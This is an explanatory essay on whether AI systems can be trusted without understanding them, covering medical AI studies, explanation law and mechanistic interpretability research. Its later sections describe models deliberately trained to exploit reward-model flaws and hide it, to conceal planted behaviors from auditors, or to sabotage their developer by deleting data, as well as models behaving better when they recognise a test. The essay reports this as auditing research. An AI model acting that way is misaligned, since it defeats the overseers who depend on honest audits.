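Many people think that tested performance matters more than understanding. Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with new pacemakers check their own pulse at first and gradually stop. On this view, trust means expecting a system to do a particular job. Someone has to specify the tasks, the conditions the system must work under and what counts as success, then gather evidence that it will succeed.

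Shen concludes that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people need to be able to run the model on whatever inputs they choose. A transparent model that performs badly deserves less trust than a black box that performs well, and people given an explanation must also decide whether to trust it. Shen does see advantages in interpretability, which can work with less data and helps when nobody has fully specified the task.

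That last advantage applies in many real cases. In a well-known example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, and an accuracy test on similar records would not have revealed the problem. Shen's answer would presumably be to test the model on the decision it will inform. But someone must first notice that predicting who will die under existing care is different from deciding who can safely go home, and reading the model is a good way to notice this.

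Also, few of the people in the brief's examples can meet Shen's condition. A rejected bank customer or job applicant can't run the model at will. Testing may satisfy the bank or a regulator, but the customer still has to trust them.

The case for testing is especially strong in medicine, where doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium works is still uncertain. On this view, a blanket preference for simple models is a "lethal prejudice," because patients could die if a simpler model is chosen over a black box that detects more cancers.

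Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that the benefit to patients depends on how doctors use a prediction as well as on its accuracy. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Suppose a black box is right 95 percent of the time and doctors follow it in 60 percent of cases, relying otherwise on their own judgment, which is right 80 percent of the time. The final decision is then right in 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89 percent of cases. If an interpretable system is right only 92 percent of the time but doctors follow it in 90 percent of cases, the final decision is right more often, in 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8 percent of cases.

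These figures are invented, and the result depends on doctors following the interpretable system more often. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm if they found it opaque, but they give no example of a less accurate, interpretable system that led to healthier patients. Their argument justifies comparing systems by patients' outcomes, but it doesn't establish which system would produce better ones.

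### What people do with a transparent model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tests part of this reply in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in all. Rudner and Toner cite the paper in an endnote to their sentence on the spread of automated decisions, but they don't mention its results, which bear directly on their advice.

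Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Only some participants could see the model's parameters. The researchers chose the apartments and parameters so that the models' predictions matched in almost every case. Any difference in participants' behavior therefore came from the number of features or whether they could see the parameters.

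The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model practiced on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, its prediction of $1.5 million was far too high.

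People who saw the transparent two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions, and the average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though doing so would have improved their estimates.

People who could see the model's parameters were also worse at catching its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, and stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. Those with the transparent two-feature model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's. On the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, people with transparent models made less accurate estimates, and people with no model were the most accurate.

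The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants, and got much the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 people first made their own estimates and then revised them after seeing the model's. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

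Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Transparency again made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model, but this time it didn't make them worse at spotting mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout, and that estimating the price first had made them look at the layout more carefully. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants about unusual apartments. Without the warning, people with the transparent model were again worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. The warning helped both groups, and the difference between them disappeared.

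These results weaken the assumption that people will use a model more wisely if they can see how it works. However, the participants were untrained people doing a short task about apartments, so doctors and loan officers may behave differently. The participants also used the model one case at a time, whereas an engineer who reviewed it beforehand could see that it adds $350,000 per bathroom and predict that it would overprice small apartments with several bathrooms. Readable models may therefore be more useful to people who check a system than to people who use it every day, and a simple warning may help daily users more.

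### What the law asks for

Even a well-tested system may leave the people it affects without an explanation of its decisions. Rudner and Toner start from the premise that people can ask for the reasons behind a decision, and they cite *Accountability of AI Under the Law* by Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues. By that paper's fairly modest standard, an explanation should help people find out which factors mattered most, whether changing one would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently. Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish this from access to a system's inner workings, just as people can explain their choices without describing the signals in their brains.

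The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 86 covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. The person can ask the organization that made the decision for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, the category this right depends on.

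EU data protection law already gives people a related right. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that such a customer can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company may be able to meet this duty by showing how different personal data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a complex formula. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

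Rudin complained that EU rules required only an explanation and left it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The ruling partly addresses this, since a plausible explanation of a decision is no longer enough if the system worked differently.

In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, but under its official commentary they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can simply list "length of residence" as a reason.

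These rules don't rule out deep networks, since none of them requires anyone to understand every parameter of a model. But they do require a true account of the decision, which can be hard to get from a complex model. Changing one factor at a time can miss the real reasons, as with the dog's muzzle and ears. A lender that uses a short list of rules can read the reason from the rule that applied.

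## Whether deep networks have become understandable since 2021

The most debated deep networks today are language models, which the brief mentions only in passing. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Rudner and Toner's standard for full understanding covers a model's training as well as its predictions. Most interpretability researchers have studied only the predictions, trying to find out how a finished model gets from a prompt to an answer.

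Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct the computations inside a trained network from its parameters and its activations, the numbers its units output for a particular input. In a 2024 TED talk, Toner repeated the brief's point that people can look inside the "black box" but struggle to make sense of the numbers there. Her talk was more optimistic than the brief that this would change.

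### Why one neuron can respond to several things

Early researchers found many units, or neurons, that did not stand for a single concept, which made networks harder to understand. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

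Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts. It represents "law" by the activations (1, 0), "Hebrew" by (−0.5, 0.87) and "DNA" by (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. A text about law gives a total of 1 for law and −0.5 for each of the others. If the later layer turns negative totals into zero, only the total for law remains.

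The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If all three occur at once, their activations add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first one changes in response to all three concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the list of activations x into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

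h = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

A, D, b and c hold the autoencoder's parameters, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training looks for the parameters that minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

The first term measures the rebuilding error, and the second penalizes active entries. In the example, one unit of "law" gives exactly (1, 0), as do two units of "law" plus one each of "Hebrew" and "DNA." The entries add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the simpler description gets the smaller penalty.

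Researchers call each entry of h a feature and label it by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic rewrote a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. Anthropic later found more than 30 million features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

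### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how the model uses them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features approximately replace the original neurons. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how strongly each feature affected the others and draw the important effects as a graph.

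One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is," which the model correctly completed with "Austin." The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or memorized a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model toward naming a capital. Together these strengthened the features for answering "Austin." The graph also had a shortcut that bypassed Texas, so the model seems to have used both methods.

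The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing activations in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

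They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento."

This explanation shows much more than a saliency map, which could at most have marked "Dallas" and "capital" as important. The researchers could also use it to predict a different outcome and then produce that outcome, which Rudner and Toner had found saliency maps did not allow.

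Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers study a replacement model that doesn't exactly match the original, and they fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also don't explain how the model's attention layers choose which information to move between words. Their examples show that some mechanisms can be found, which is useful to scientists, but a bank that has to explain every loan refusal couldn't use a method that works about a quarter of the time.

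### Searching for a planted objective

An inspector seeking assurance about a model needs to know whether it has any general tendency that its developers didn't intend, and explaining one answer isn't enough to show that. In 2025, to test whether investigators could find such a tendency, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

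Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described the exercise on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Only some teams could use sparse autoencoders. Most teams eventually found the objective, and the fastest team had an autoencoder. One of its members, in New York, finished before the members on the Pacific coast had started work. The Pacific coast members formed a separate team, which did less well.

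This is encouraging, but with so few teams it's impossible to separate the tool's contribution from the skill of the people using it. Sam Marks, who led the work at Anthropic, has since said that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to the autoencoder. His comment makes the exercise weaker evidence for the value of looking inside the model. It also suggests that someone who has the training data should start by searching it, though outside auditors may not have access to it.

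Anthropic's *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained not to disclose it when asked. Researchers can use them to compare tools on many cases, which matters because a single planted objective can't show how often auditors would succeed. But these behaviors were still planted deliberately, and problems that arise by accident could be easier or harder to find.

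### A simpler tool that did better

Sparse autoencoders find features without anyone specifying what to look for. A probe starts with a specific question and labeled examples. To detect harmful requests, researchers record a model's activations x for harmful and harmless prompts and fit a linear model:

score = w·x + b

A positive score means "harmful." This is the same kind of model as the brief's salary formula, with activations as its inputs.

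Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches in 2025, using the Gemma 2 model. They wanted to detect harmful intent even when a prompt contained a jailbreak, wording designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others with different jailbreaks. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters without following it.

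Probes that used all the activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

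The features did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, which a probe could have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well. The DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Marks objected that the experiment didn't test what it seemed to. Even an autoencoder that separated a model's concepts perfectly might not produce a better detector, because a detector that uses few concepts doesn't necessarily generalize better. He also thinks a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability. Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of several disappointments, and that it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for autoencoders if they were as good as people had hoped.

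Both points seem right. The result counts against autoencoders as monitors but is weaker evidence about whether their features are real. A probe can flag a request that looks harmful, but it gives no reason that a person could examine. A bank customer would learn no more from a probe than from the original decision. Probes take little enough compute to run on every request, but Nanda cautions that attackers haven't yet had much chance to test them.

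### How much understanding is enough

Amodei hopes interpretability will provide something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. In 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" on this happening within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that such a scan might come too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

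Nanda once hoped that researchers might understand everything important in a model, but he told 80,000 Hours that this "hasn't really panned out." He no longer expects anyone to understand a model so fully that the unexplained part is too small to hide deception. He doesn't think any other method can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive either, and he expects partial tools to be useful alongside other safeguards.

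Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, describes the hope as picking up 90 percent of the concepts a model uses 90 percent of the time. Taken literally, that means a monitor would catch 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and miss almost one in five. That could be good enough for studying a strange answer, or for one of several checks, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model honest, especially if the misses aren't random.

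In December 2025 Nanda's team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers choose a measurable task connected to safety, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on an online forum, argues that this favors methods that improve a score over methods that produce understanding. The objection matters for the brief's purposes because a court needs an account of the decision, which a better score wouldn't supply. But without some outside test, researchers can easily mistake a plausible story for understanding.

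### Old mistakes in new methods

Critics think that interpretability methods have produced plausible but misleading explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people. Standard analyses that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders, probes and even tests that alter a network can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same weakness in some saliency maps in 2018.

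Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the problem. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had held some of the parts at random values instead of letting training set them:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
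| Changing the model's output through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They conclude that the usual measures can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, though this doesn't show that the features are meaningless. The Dallas experiment is harder to dismiss than an average score, because the researchers labeled their features before intervening and the swap produced one particular city. But partly random autoencoders did as well at changing outputs, so such experiments would be more convincing if they included a comparison with them.

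The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* (2025), traces the repeated disappointments to a failure to decide what explanations are for. She and her coauthors want anyone who proposes a method to name the decision it should improve and how people will use it. They would also check in advance how much even an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information. If the possible gain is very small, researchers learn nothing about the explanation from an experiment in which people don't improve.

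### The return to single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. He counts positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, the median neuron in the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

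Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and finally "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." The texts that activate it look arbitrary without this history. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one draws the line.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of an Anthropic program, avoids some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about a password-cracking tool and about the Bible. In both cases it promotes the word "John," for John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent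 of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those represented related concepts.

If neurons are readable, researchers may not need a replacement model, with its errors and gaps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have already traced computations directly through neurons and found that this gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features.

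Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed evidence from one model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test of whether a description is precise.

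A network can be too large to understand even if each of its parts is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Lipton's warning about linear models with thousands of inputs applies here. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could follow 286,000 of them through the choice of one word. Software could search and summarize them, but then people would have to check the summary.

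### What training did to the model

The new work on neurons also begins to address the rest of the brief's standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviors the training had introduced. They also studied methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, a difference that a test of the model's answers could easily miss.

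Small networks make it easiest to study whether different training would have produced a different model, because researchers can train them repeatedly. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier, with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version.

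Anthropic had earlier tried to design more readable language models by changing the rule that determines each neuron's output, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly suggest a clear meaning rose from 35 to 60 percent, with no loss of performance. But the change may have made other features even harder to find, so a higher share of readable neurons doesn't necessarily mean a more readable model.

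These results suggest that the brief's "or even if" was too pessimistic about parts of networks. They don't yet show how a large commercial model would have turned out if trained on different data. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, outsiders also can't check whether the findings apply to companies' unpublished architectures, though some of them probably do.

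### Use in developers' own checks

Developers already use some of these tools to assess their models. But a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can try to counter this by steering, or adding numbers to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

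Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to mandate such checks, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He would instead make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Outsiders could then see which tools a company had used, but they would also need to know how often those tools miss problems.

Anthropic has begun to test its own audits. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, and used them in a blind test of whether auditors would notice. It didn't train these models to conceal the sabotage, so they are an easier test than a model that tries to avoid detection.
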